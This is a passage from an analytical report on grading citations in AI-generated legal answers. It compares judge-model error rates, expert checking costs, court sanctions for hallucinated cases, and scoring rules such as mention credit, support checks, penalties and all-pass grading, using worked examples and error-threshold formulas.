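The differences in F1 on factual support are small enough that they could be due to chance, but models with similar scores made very different errors. The sources supported 115 of the 624 claims. The published rates imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 of these and wrongly accepted about 12 unsupported claims. GPT-5.4-mini, with nearly the same F1, wrongly rejected about 21 and wrongly accepted about 71.

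Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is judges rejecting sound citations. That fits GPT-OSS-120B but not GPT-5.4-mini. They point out that judges rejected at least about 86% of every type of altered claim. But more than 100 unaltered claims also lacked support, and GPT-5.4-mini probably accepted many of those. Anyone choosing a judge would do better to count its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances on their own material than to compare F1 scores.

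More expensive models were not reliably better either. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, without a clear advantage on support. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini led the two F1 columns, but both were among the six models that voted on the labels, which may have helped them. On the disputed decisions that a human settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on support. The comparison uses only one document, which has an unusual number of errors, and little of it concerns law or medicine.

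Li and colleagues' tests are closer to legal grading. Their expert audited 837 of the automatic checker's verdicts on real model reports and agreed with the label about 90% of the time. The two labels led to the same score 94% of the time, because some labels carry equal marks. When they ran the model judge twice on the same statute citations, it repeated its label on about 90% of both fidelity and applicability judgments.

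The audit may overstate the checker's accuracy, because the expert who did it had also led most of the work on the checker's rules. A second expert, less involved in the project, relabelled the statute citations. The two experts agreed on every verdict about existence, 88.2% of those about applicability and 79.6% of those about fidelity. On fidelity, the first expert agreed with the model more often (87.6%) than with the second expert. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be cases on which competent lawyers would disagree, such as whether a missing condition is a minor omission or a key one.

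## Who should do the checking, and what it costs

An evaluator can check citations while grading, the system that wrote the answer can check them before responding, or the reader can check them before relying on the answer. Giving credit just for mentioning an authority saves the evaluator this work but leaves the system and the reader to catch any bad citations.

### The evaluator's bill

Yu and colleagues say a legal expert can need around 45 minutes to evaluate one answer thoroughly, including checking the citations, verifying the reasoning and deciding whether the law applies. They give this figure as an example, not a measured average.

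If a benchmark compared ten models on 500 questions, experts would have 5,000 answers to grade. At 45 minutes each, grading would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one lawyer. At $200 an hour, it would cost $750,000.

Writing the questions also takes many hours, but the developer does it only once. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four attorney-hours to build each item in Legal Research Bench, including a reference answer, sources and a rubric. At that rate, 500 questions would take 2,000 hours. Each model tested then adds 375 hours of checking, so by the sixth model the checking has taken longer than the writing.

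Both teams had experts grade only a sample of the answers. Yu and colleagues had five models answer 224 questions. Grading all 1,120 answers at 45 minutes each would have taken 840 hours. For their most detailed comparison, experts graded 100 answers, with one expert per answer. Drozdov and colleagues had attorneys grade 45 answers to test a model judge, which then graded everything.

Software is much cheaper, although the price per citation is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues measured effort in steps instead of dollars, and their GPT-5 agent averaged 15.3 steps for a short excerpt from a brief. Legal Research Bench provides a rough cost estimate for a related job. Its agents searched for the law, read it and wrote an answer for an average of $0.24 to $7.34 a question, depending on the model, or about 4 to 82 cents for each authority they cited. Checking a citation may take less work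 than finding it, or more if the source is hard to locate.

The answers in that study cited about seven authorities on average. An expert who spends 45 minutes on such an answer spends over six minutes per citation, which costs about $21 at $200 an hour. The expert spends some of that time on the reasoning, but the gap is still very large.

An evaluator could therefore have software check every citation and ask experts to review only those it rejects. If the software rejected a fifth of the citations, the experts' work would fall from 3,750 hours to about 750. Any bad citations the software accepted would still earn credit.

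An evaluator who only wants to know how often a model's citations are bad needs even less checking. If 10% are bad, a random sample of 300 will usually give a rate within three or four percentage points of the true rate. The margin is wider if bad citations cluster in the same answers. Checking 300 citations would take an expert about 32 hours per model. The sample shows users how far they can trust the model's citations, but it can't be used to correct each answer's score.

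### Checks by the system that wrote the answer

The system that writes an answer can often check it with the least extra work, because it may already have the source open. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a connector that lets AI assistants search court records as they work (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Drozdov and colleagues found that the stronger agents in their study tended to read and verify authorities, while others kept searching.

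A system can also make checking easier for everyone else by attaching the supporting passage and its page number. The evaluator or reader then only has to confirm that the passage is genuine and compare it with the claim, without searching a whole opinion.

But a system's own assurance means little without an independent source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material.

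### The case for leaving it to the reader

A reasonable defence of mention credit is that a citation lets someone else do the checking. If an answer gives the 180-day deadline for the second Minnesota affidavit and cites § 145.682, a lawyer can confirm the rule in a few minutes without having to find the section first. The lawyer must check the law before filing anything anyway, so a check by the evaluator partly duplicates that work. The evaluator may also have no access to the source.

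Access is an obstacle in the United States. Liu and colleagues report that the official system for federal court records charges by the page, and that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per search. CourtListener is free but incomplete. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers all its courts. An Ontario tribunal observed that checking whether a case exists on CanLII takes only "a simple search".

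An American evaluator without a subscription has a fair reason to skip checking whether a case supports the claim, but little excuse for not checking that the case exists. Free Law Project has a lookup service for developers that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it can't find. A flagged case may still be real, so it needs a second search. As Hicks points out, the lookup doesn't replace checking whether a case supports the claim.

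The reader also can't check everything. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors in a document, such as a misstated holding, from omissions, such as a missing controlling case. A lawyer can look up a case the answer cites, but has to redo the research to find one it leaves out. An evaluator with an expert's rubric can spot the omission immediately.

It therefore seems sensible for evaluators to look for missing authorities and for readers to verify the ones cited. The drawback, which the defence of mention credit leaves out, is that a reader who opens a case usually helps only one client, whereas an evaluator's findings about a tool can help everyone who uses it.

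### The lawyer's duty to check

American lawyers have a duty to check. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised them to match the amount of checking to the AI tool and the task. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. Under that rule, anyone who files a document written with AI must "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes, and their signature certifies that they did so.

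Appeals courts have enforced the duty to verify. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) found that a lawyer used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief, failed to verify it, and was then not forthcoming with the court. Two months later, in *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the obligation to verify citations and propositions applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", in a passage quoted by the think tank AEI. The lawyer in *Farris* had used Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

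The penalties vary considerably. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit ordered lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported in November that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities but penalised only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

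In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 case in Oregon, the side that had cited fake cases deleted them but kept the statements of law they were cited for. Vaquill reports that the court refused to treat this as a correction and called it a cover-up. The payments eventually reached $110,204.38. Removing a bad citation does not show that the claim it was cited for is sound, so a lawyer who wants to keep the claim has to find real support for it.

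The defence of mention credit relies on a lawyer's duty to check citations, but the extent of that duty depends partly on earlier testing. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer can check less when such testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on" a tool's results. Benchmarks are a natural place to look for this evidence, but a benchmark that gives mention credit can't provide it for citations. Its evaluator leaves the checking to a lawyer who decides how much to check partly from the evaluator's results.

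Williams found a similar gap in New York's rules and guidance, which repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. Courts and bar associations use training, checklists and written policies instead. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams attributes this to the policy not specifying how much checking the tool and task needed. But more detailed instructions might not have helped a lawyer who ignored the simple one.

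### Whether readers do check

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In almost all of them, a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October for the United Kingdom alone.

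The number of cases may now be falling. In a study published in June, Liu and colleagues reported steady growth, but Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem.

If Charlotin is right about the cause, the decline shows that models invent fewer cases, not that lawyers check more. The database also can't show how often lawyers check, because it doesn't include the invented cases they catch before filing.

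Many lawyers probably do check AI-written briefs, but the threat of sanctions has plainly not persuaded all of them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check because sanctions have made failing to check more expensive than checking. But the incentive depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers by October 2026, up from 18 by the end of 2024. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and where an entry gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000.

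People may be less likely to check a citation that looks plausible. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said that they hadn't known AI could invent material, or that they had thought of it as something like Westlaw. This is weak evidence of what they believed, because lawyers facing punishment have a reason to say it. Still, the mistake is believable, since an invented citation looks just like one from a legal database. Liu and colleagues report that other lawyers told courts they hadn't had time to check.

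When the filer doesn't check the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The division of labour works much less well for people without a lawyer. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. They usually have no access to commercial databases, and many don't know that AI can invent cases. New York's model rule still gives them the same duty to review and certify that lawyers have. Williams notes that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so an AI system may be the only adviser they have.

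*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the writers checked the advice by comparing several models, and some asked a Reddit community before acting. Most accounts didn't mention checking, though some of those writers may have checked without saying so. Comparing models doesn't replace opening the source, because two models can repeat the same mistake.

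*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* offers more encouraging but less direct evidence from medicine. It reports that physicians continue to review AI-written documents such as discharge summaries because mistakes could harm patients. But a doctor can check a summary against the patient's record without opening any references, so this shows little about how often doctors read cited guidelines.

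A reader needs professional knowledge as much as willingness to check the source. A doctor who opened the cholesterol guideline cited for the 37-year-old man could see that he was too young for the recommendation, but the man himself might see only that it recommends statins and feel reassured. Mention credit assumes that the reader could catch the mistake, which is much harder to defend for a tool aimed at patients than for one that doctors use.

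### Whether checking cancels out the time saved

A professional who checks everything may find that the tool saves little time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand. The net value is then often negligible:

net value = time saved in producing the work − time spent verifying it

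In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and bases it on lawyers' duties of honesty and on AI's lack of transparency and "disconnection from reality". LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* explains that, in Yuvaraj's view, automatic checkers don't solve the problem because they may have the same weaknesses. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

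The Canadian legal magazine Slaw published a reply, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts, so checking AI output is ordinary practice, and that a reasonable first draft still saves time because editing is faster than writing from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no timing studies showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways.

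A practitioner answered in the comments that the difference is obvious, because a lawyer who looks up a case from a textbook will find it, but one who looks up an invented case can search for a long time before concluding it doesn't exist. This seems right for fabricated citations, though free lookup tools shorten the search. It applies less to misattributed ones, because a lawyer has to read a real case to check that it supports the claim, wherever the citation came from.

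Judging by the few available figures, Yuvaraj's conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. Forty-five minutes to check an answer is far less than the four hours it takes to build a Legal Research Bench item. The comparison is rough, because the four hours include writing the question and the rubric, and neither figure comes from lawyers working for clients. A lawyer who also has to look for missing authorities could easily use up the difference.

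Slaw's reply also undermines the case for relying on readers, because it asserts that many litigators don't read the cases they cite and instead reuse old arguments or rely on headnotes, the short summaries printed above an opinion. The practitioner in the comments had never seen this in more than 30 years of practice, and neither offers data. But if Slaw is right, the checking it calls part of the job often doesn't happen, with or without AI.

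The time a tool saves also depends on how many of its citations are sound. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to confirm a good citation and 20 minutes to conclude that a case doesn't exist. An answer with ten good citations takes 50 minutes to check. If four of the ten are invented, checking takes 110 minutes, and the lawyer still has to find replacements. Under mention credit, the two answers could get the same score.

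## How citation verdicts enter the score, and what happens to correct content

After a judge marks a citation as good or bad, a scoring rule determines how the verdict affects the score. An evaluator can withhold the points for a bad citation, deduct extra points, fail the whole answer, or score citations separately from content. The choice of rule can move an answer from first place to last even if the verdicts stay the same.

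### Three answers to the Minnesota question

Suppose the rubric for the Minnesota question has four criteria, worth 24 points in total, and three answers meet them as follows:

| Criterion | Points | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the first affidavit goes with the summons and complaint | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| States that the second affidavit is due within 180 days after discovery commences | 7 | yes | yes | no |
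| Names § 145.682 | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Cites a supporting case | 4 | invented case | no | yes |

X and Y both get the law right, but X adds a case that doesn't exist and Y cites nothing. Z leaves out the 180-day deadline, but its statute and case are real and support what it says. These are their scores under different rules:

| Scoring rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention credit | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
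| Support check | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Support check, minus 6 points for a fabricated citation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Zero for any answer with a bad source | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Content score (out of 15 points) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Citation score, after a support check (out of 9 points) | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only X's score changes across the first four rows, because Y and Z contain no bad citations. With mention credit, X leads Z by 7 points, the value of the deadline that Z omits. A support check removes the 4 points X received for the invented case, and the penalty subtracts another 6. This 10-point loss is more than the deadline is worth, so X falls behind Z.

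A penalty of more than 3 points puts X below Z, and one of more than 5 also puts it below Y. An evaluator who chooses 6 has decided that inventing one case is worse than omitting a deadline that can end the client's claim. That may be right for a reader who would file the answer unchanged. But a lawyer who looks up every case would waste some time on X's invented one and still get the law right, but could check everything in Z and miss the deadline.

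With a support check but no penalty, X scores 0.83, the same as if it had cited no case. The invented case no longer earns credit, but it doesn't lower the score either.

### Deducting points for a bad citation

*EvidenceAgentBench*, the benchmark on summarising clinical evidence, makes large deductions of 6 points for a source the agent never retrieved and 4 for an irrelevant one.

An answer can earn at most 12 points, and the study counts any score below 0.6 as a failure. The deduction for one unretrieved source leaves an otherwise perfect answer with at most 6 points, a score of 0.5, so the whole answer fails.

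Across 940 runs, ten answers lost these 6 points for citing an identifier that the agent had not retrieved. Eight of the identifiers were miscopied from ones it had retrieved, and two of those eight happened to belong to other real papers. Only one of the ten was neither real nor similar to anything the agent had found. All ten answers failed, and nine would have passed without the deduction.

A mistyped identifier stops the reader from finding the source, so some deduction seems fair. But deducting as much for a typo as for an invented source fails a lot of sound content. In the main test, the agent wrote 639 answers after reading the relevant review, and 15 of them failed. All 15 had lost points for a citation and would have passed without those deductions.

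Whether an answer receives the 4-point deduction also depends heavily on which model judges it. The original judge applied the deduction to 29 answers, 12 of which failed only because of it. In 18 of the 29, according to the judge's explanation, the answer had presented the source as indirect or as background. When other models regraded a set of 169 answers, one applied the deduction to 43% of them and another to 5%, compared with 1% for the original judge. Each such disagreement changes the score substantially, since 4 points is at least a third of the total.

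A penalty therefore works best for faults that a program or an examiner can identify with little interpretation. Nagl recommends that examiners define "cardinal errors", those serious enough to override other credit, before grading begins. The list could include an invented case but not a mistyped page number. Nagl also suggests judging later steps against the writer's own earlier decision, so that the writer loses points for a mistake only once.

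Overlapping criteria can cause the same problem. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, requires that no two criteria overlap, so that the total doesn't count anything twice. In the Minnesota rubric, X loses 4 points for lacking a supporting case and 6 for inventing one, which are arguably separate faults. If the rubric also penalized "misleading legal information", X would lose points for the invention twice.

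### Failing the whole answer

Legal Research Bench has the strictest rule, called all-pass grading. An answer passes if it meets every criterion and its cited authorities pass verification, and otherwise gets nothing. Drozdov and colleagues asked the attorneys who wrote the benchmark's 413 questions to include only criteria that a correct answer must meet. X would fail for its invented case, Y for its missing citations and Z for the missing deadline.

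Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the study, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly and earned 85.4% of the points with partial credit. Newer models do better, and by November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the Drozdov and colleagues leaderboard with 55.77% on the 208-question private test set, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75%.

Bad sources explain only a small part of the gap between full and partial credit. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check. Missing content caused many more failures, and on 29.5% of questions models missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria.

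The source check still matters for answers that are otherwise complete. About 31.5% of all runs met every criterion, but only 27.2% passed outright, because roughly one in seven of the complete answers failed over a source. Under partial credit alone, the answers that failed would all have received full marks.

The check tests links, so it may fail an answer that cites the right case through a broken link. It can also pass an answer that cites a real case for a point the case doesn't support, unless one of the criteria catches the misstatement.

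The leaderboard's explanation for all-pass grading is that "a partially correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one", because it can read as sound while leaving out something critical. This describes Z well, but it is a less convincing reason to fail an answer that includes every rule and has a broken link, which a lawyer could fix in a minute.

All-pass grading also hides the difference between these cases. On the question about the leased trailers, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all verified, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 and cited nothing. Both got zero, as would an answer that was wrong throughout. A developer improving these models would need to know that Claude has to research more thoroughly and Kimi has to cite its sources.

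Models fully passed 41.8% of the time on questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% of the time on those with 13 or more. Harder questions may have longer rubrics, but each added criterion also gives an answer another chance to fail.

### Reporting content and sources separately

*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), from the legal AI company Harvey, describes a benchmark of law-firm tasks that scores answers and sources separately. The answer score uses the same arithmetic as PRBench, with negative points for faults such as hallucinations. The source score is the share of correct statements that the model supports with an accurate source.

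Harvey derives each sourcing point from a content point. If the rubric requires the answer to state that a termination fee is $10,000,000, a separate point requires a source for that statement. An answer can therefore earn full credit for stating the fee and none for sourcing it.

Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024), a later post about the source score, explains that a statement or link earns the point if it connects the sentence to a specific document that proves it. The source does not have to identify the passage within that document. Unnecessary sources do not change the score.

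Under these rules, X would probably get a perfect source score. Section 145.682 proves both rules X states, so the invented case is unnecessary. X would lose points for the case only if the rubric for the answer score penalized hallucinations. Z would also get a perfect source score, because the one rule it states has good support, while Y would get zero.

The two scores are also less independent than they appear. When Harvey prompted general-purpose models to include sources, the models invented quotations and page numbers, which lowered both their answer scores and their source scores. In Harvey's examples, the answers also became shorter and less complete. Harvey decided not to require sources in its prompts because that would unfairly lower the answer scores.

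This makes the first published source scores hard to interpret. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* reports that Harvey's system scored 74% for answers and 68% for sources, while GPT-4o scored 61% and 24%, and Claude 3.5 scored 8% for sources. These figures partly reflect which systems offer sources without being asked, and Harvey designed both the test and the top-scoring system. The scores are also outdated. Google (2025) announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 85.02% on the benchmark, and Ding (2026), in *Harvey AI Launches Global Legal Benchmark for UK, Australia, Spain*, reported that leading models scored roughly 90% on its core tasks.

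Li and colleagues also keep two scores for their Chinese legal research reports, one of which is a form of mention credit. For each rubric item, a judge looks for legal support in the report. A case earns 2 points out of 3 if the report clearly uses it for the item's main point, and 3 if it also describes the case's facts, reasoning, conclusion or rule. A parallel scale covers statutes, and the item gets the higher of the two marks. Nobody checks at this stage whether the case exists. The marks for existence, fidelity and applicability go into a separate trust score.

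Mention credit does little harm here, because the support score measures only how much of the report is backed by cited authority, and the trust score measures whether that authority is good. A reader who saw only the support score could be badly misled.

Even a separate source score can combine very different faults. Alexander says that CoCoBench, Thomson Reuters's benchmark, distinguishes claims with proper support from those with no citation, incorrect reasoning, a fabricated authority or the wrong source. It also has separate categories for a reasonable inference that a passage partly supports and a claim whose real support is in a different authority. A developer can see what to fix from these categories, but not from a source score of 0.56.

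### How Harvey's later benchmarks changed the rule

Harvey's 2026 benchmarks combine content and citations again. In March, the company released BigLaw Bench: Research, which asks a model to search for US case law and write an answer with citations. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, Toulme (2026) explains that many partly correct answers are still useful. For instance, a slightly wrong analysis with good citations to the main cases gives a lawyer a head start. Answers generally became unhelpful when they met less than 60% of the criteria.

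Two months later, Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, which has 1,250 tasks and uses all-pass grading. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, list citations as one kind of pass-or-fail criterion, alongside facts, deadlines, dollar amounts and formatting. They argue that a report on a company takeover that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

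This rule has a large effect on the results. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which runs the benchmark on 120 private tasks, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in November. It met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks.

The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete only about 10% of such tasks. The actual figure is higher, so the missed criteria probably cluster in certain tasks. Still, work that is otherwise complete can fail because of a single missing citation.

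Harvey's two positions are compatible if the answers have different uses. A lawyer starting research can build on a partial answer with sound citations, so partial credit reflects its value fairly well. A report to a company's board has to be complete, so an answer like Z could be dangerous there, even though it would be quite useful to the lawyer.

### Combining precision and recall

Yu and colleagues score precision and recall separately, but combine them when they compare their method, called DeCE, with expert grades. They use F2, a version of the F1 score that gives recall more weight. With precision P and recall R:

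F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Their method gives every criterion equal weight. Suppose the reference answer for the Minnesota question contains the two rules, the statute and the case that Z cites, and that the judge gives mention credit.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Z | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

F1 penalizes X's invented case and Z's missing deadline equally. F2 scores X well above Z because it penalizes omissions more than unsupported additions.

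Yu and colleagues give two reasons for favouring recall. Their automated scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.80 for recall and 0.69 for precision. Legal questions also often have good authorities that the reference answer omits, and the precision score wrongly counts those as errors.

The second reason is strong. If X had cited a real, relevant case that was missing from the reference answer, its precision would still be 0.75, and a heavy penalty for low precision would punish good research. F2 protects sound unlisted cases by keeping that penalty light, but invented cases then get the same light penalty because the method can't distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues suggest two remedies. A judge could accept an unlisted case that establishes the same rule, and experts could review authorities that recur in answers and add the good ones to the reference.

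The first reason is weaker, because emphasising the part of the score that best matches the experts naturally makes the combined score match them better too. DeCE's F2 score had a correlation of 0.78 with an F2 score calculated from the experts' precision and recall marks, compared with 0.35 for a model judge that gave one overall grade.

That comparison covers 100 answers, each graded by a single expert. When experts instead gave an overall grade from 0 to 4, the correlation with DeCE's F2 was 0.46, while the judge that also gave overall grades reached 0.59. The 0.78 correlation is therefore good evidence that the method reproduces what experts do when they count criteria, but weaker evidence that F2 reflects how good experts think an answer is.

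### What a missing citation should cost

Y has no bad citations, so its score depends entirely on how many points the rubric assigns to citations. In the example, citations are worth 9 of the 24 points, and Z beats Y. If the statute and the case were worth 2 points each, Y would score 15 ÷ 19, or 0.79, and Z would score 12 ÷ 19, or 0.63. Z beats Y only if the citations together are worth more than the deadline's 7 points.

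*LegalScope* (2026) tests whether models that do well on legal exams can also handle real cases. Its rubric went through three versions. The first was a checklist that gave too many answers top marks. The second was stricter and fixed that, but it penalized ordinary omissions too heavily. In the final version, an answer with no legal authority gets zero for the relevance of its citations, but if it contains real analysis, it can still earn limited credit for its argument and for following the instructions.

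Under a rule like this, Y would keep some of its credit for content, but probably not all of it. That is a reasonable compromise for legal argument, where the cited authority is part of the proof.

Experts disagree on how much to deduct for a missing citation. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared model judges and human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. In one disputed answer, all six graders identified the same missing citation. One human examiner gave the answer a low mark for it, two gave high marks, and the three model judges gave marks in between. The same split appeared in all three disputed answers to that question.

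The exam's regulations didn't specify the deduction for such an omission, so both the strict and the generous marks were consistent with them. Better judges wouldn't resolve a disagreement like this. The person who writes the rubric has to decide the deduction for a missing citation, and should do so before anyone grades an answer.

### When checking reduces errors

A support check prevents some false credit, but it also causes lost credit, because any realistic checker rejects some good citations. Suppose a share p of all citations is bad, and a checker catches a share s of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones.

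| | False credit | Lost credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mention credit | p | 0 |
| Support check | p(1 − s) | (1 − p)f |

Checking lowers the total number of errors if the false credit it prevents, ps, is greater than the lost credit it causes, (1 − p)f. Rearranging gives:

p > f ÷ (s + f)

As an illustration, take a checker that catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.9%. For 1,000 citations, the results would be:

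| Share of citations that are bad | Errors with mention credit | False credit after checking | Lost credit after checking | Total errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 3% | 30 | 6 | 48.5 | 54.5 |

A citation checker removes about a third of the errors when 10% of citations are bad, but nearly doubles the errors when only 3% are bad. At the lower rate, it has many more good citations to reject by mistake than bad ones to catch.

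Counting errors this way treats false credit and lost credit as equally harmful. An evaluator who thinks false credit is w times as bad should check when:

p > f ÷ (ws + f)

With the same checker, the threshold falls to about 3.0% if false credit is twice as bad as an undeserved failure, and to 1.2% if it is five times as bad. It rises to 11.1% if false credit is only half as bad. So at a bad-citation rate of 3%, the decision depends on whether false credit does more than twice as much harm as an undeserved failure. It probably does for a tool that gives legal advice to people without a lawyer, but it may not for a rough ranking of models.

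One checker can have different thresholds for different citation errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 4.1% of valid citations in court opinions. It caught at least 93% of the citations to unrelated cases, which gives a threshold of about 4.2% for that error. It caught only 36.5% of the citations to the wrong page, which gives a threshold of about 10%.

The judge in Drozdov and colleagues' study caught slightly more faults than the illustrative checker but rejected sound work twice as often. Measured against the attorney majority, it wrongly failed 7.0% of all criteria and wrongly passed 5.6%. Since the attorneys passed 67.7% of the criteria, the judge rejected about 10% of those that deserved to pass and caught about 83% of those that deserved to fail. These rates imply a threshold of about 11%, but they cover criteria of every kind, so a citation checker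 could do better or worse.

The share of bad citations also varies. Jeong's rates of unsupported biomedical citations, 10.6% and 15.9%, are above most of these thresholds, while the best models' rate of invented sections in the Thai study is far below them. Checking whether a statute exists can still be worthwhile, because looking up a section number in a complete list rejects almost no real sections, and the threshold approaches zero as f does.

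### What errors do to averages and to whole answers

A benchmark's average can be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because false credit and lost credit pull in opposite directions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relationship between a judge's pass rate and the true rate. In the notation used here, the share of citations that passes is:

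pass rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)

When 10% of citations are bad, the illustrative checker passes 87.5% of all citations, although 90% are good. When 20% are bad, it passes 80%, which matches the share of good citations because it fails as many good citations as it passes bad ones. It still gives the wrong verdict on 8% of citations.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the average. Solving the equation above for the true share of good citations gives:

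share of good citations = (pass rate − (1 − s)) ÷ (s − f)

For the first example, this is (0.875 − 0.2) ÷ 0.75, which gives the correct value of 0.90. In practice, the evaluator must estimate s and f from an expert-checked sample, so the corrected figure has its own uncertainty.

The correction doesn't work for pure mention credit. If the judge passes every citation that looks right, including bad ones, s and f are both zero and the formula divides by zero. The pass rate is 100% whether the model invented none of its citations or half of them, so the share it invented can't be calculated from the pass rate.

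Correcting the average doesn't correct individual grades either, and the scoring rule determines how much a mistaken verdict lowers an answer's score. If the checker wrongly rejects the real case in Z, Z loses 4 of its 24 points under a support check. If the evaluator also mistakes the case for an invented one and deducts 6 more points, Z's score falls from 0.71 to 0.29 in total.

Failing the whole answer over one rejected citation magnifies the checker's mistakes the most. Suppose a fully correct answer has seven sound citations, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound citations, independently of each other. The chance that it rejects at least one, giving the answer zero, is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If the checker wrongly rejected only 0.5%, the chance would be about 3%.

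An evaluator who fails answers for bad sources therefore needs a much more reliable checker than an evaluator who only withholds a few points. One option is to fail answers only for errors that are simple to check, such as a section number that doesn't exist, and to withhold points for those that are harder to judge, such as a source that doesn't support the claim.

### Putting content and citations in separate criteria

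Much of the conflict between false credit and lost credit comes from criteria that require both content and a citation. Suppose the Minnesota rubric had a single 12-point criterion, "states the 180-day deadline and cites § 145.682". Y states the deadline correctly but doesn't cite the statute, so it would get nothing. A sympathetic judge might pass Y anyway, giving it credit for the missing citation. If the rubric instead had separate criteria, worth 7 points for the deadline and 5 for the citation, Y would get 7.

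Yu and colleagues' experts made this kind of change to a model-drafted criterion for whether an answer identified "relevant statutory requirements and supporting case law". They replaced it with one criterion for statutory or regulatory authority and another for supporting cases.

Splitting also changes scores in a predictable direction. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, divides a criterion's points equally among its parts:

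| Original criterion | How an answer gets the points, or the penalty, before splitting | Expected effect of splitting on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, joined by "and" | It must meet every part | Higher, because partial credit becomes possible |
| Positive, joined by "or" | Meeting one part is enough | Lower, because one part no longer earns everything |
| Negative, joined by "and" | It must commit every fault | Lower, because one fault now costs something |
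| Negative, joined by "or" | One fault brings the full penalty | Higher, because one fault costs only its share |

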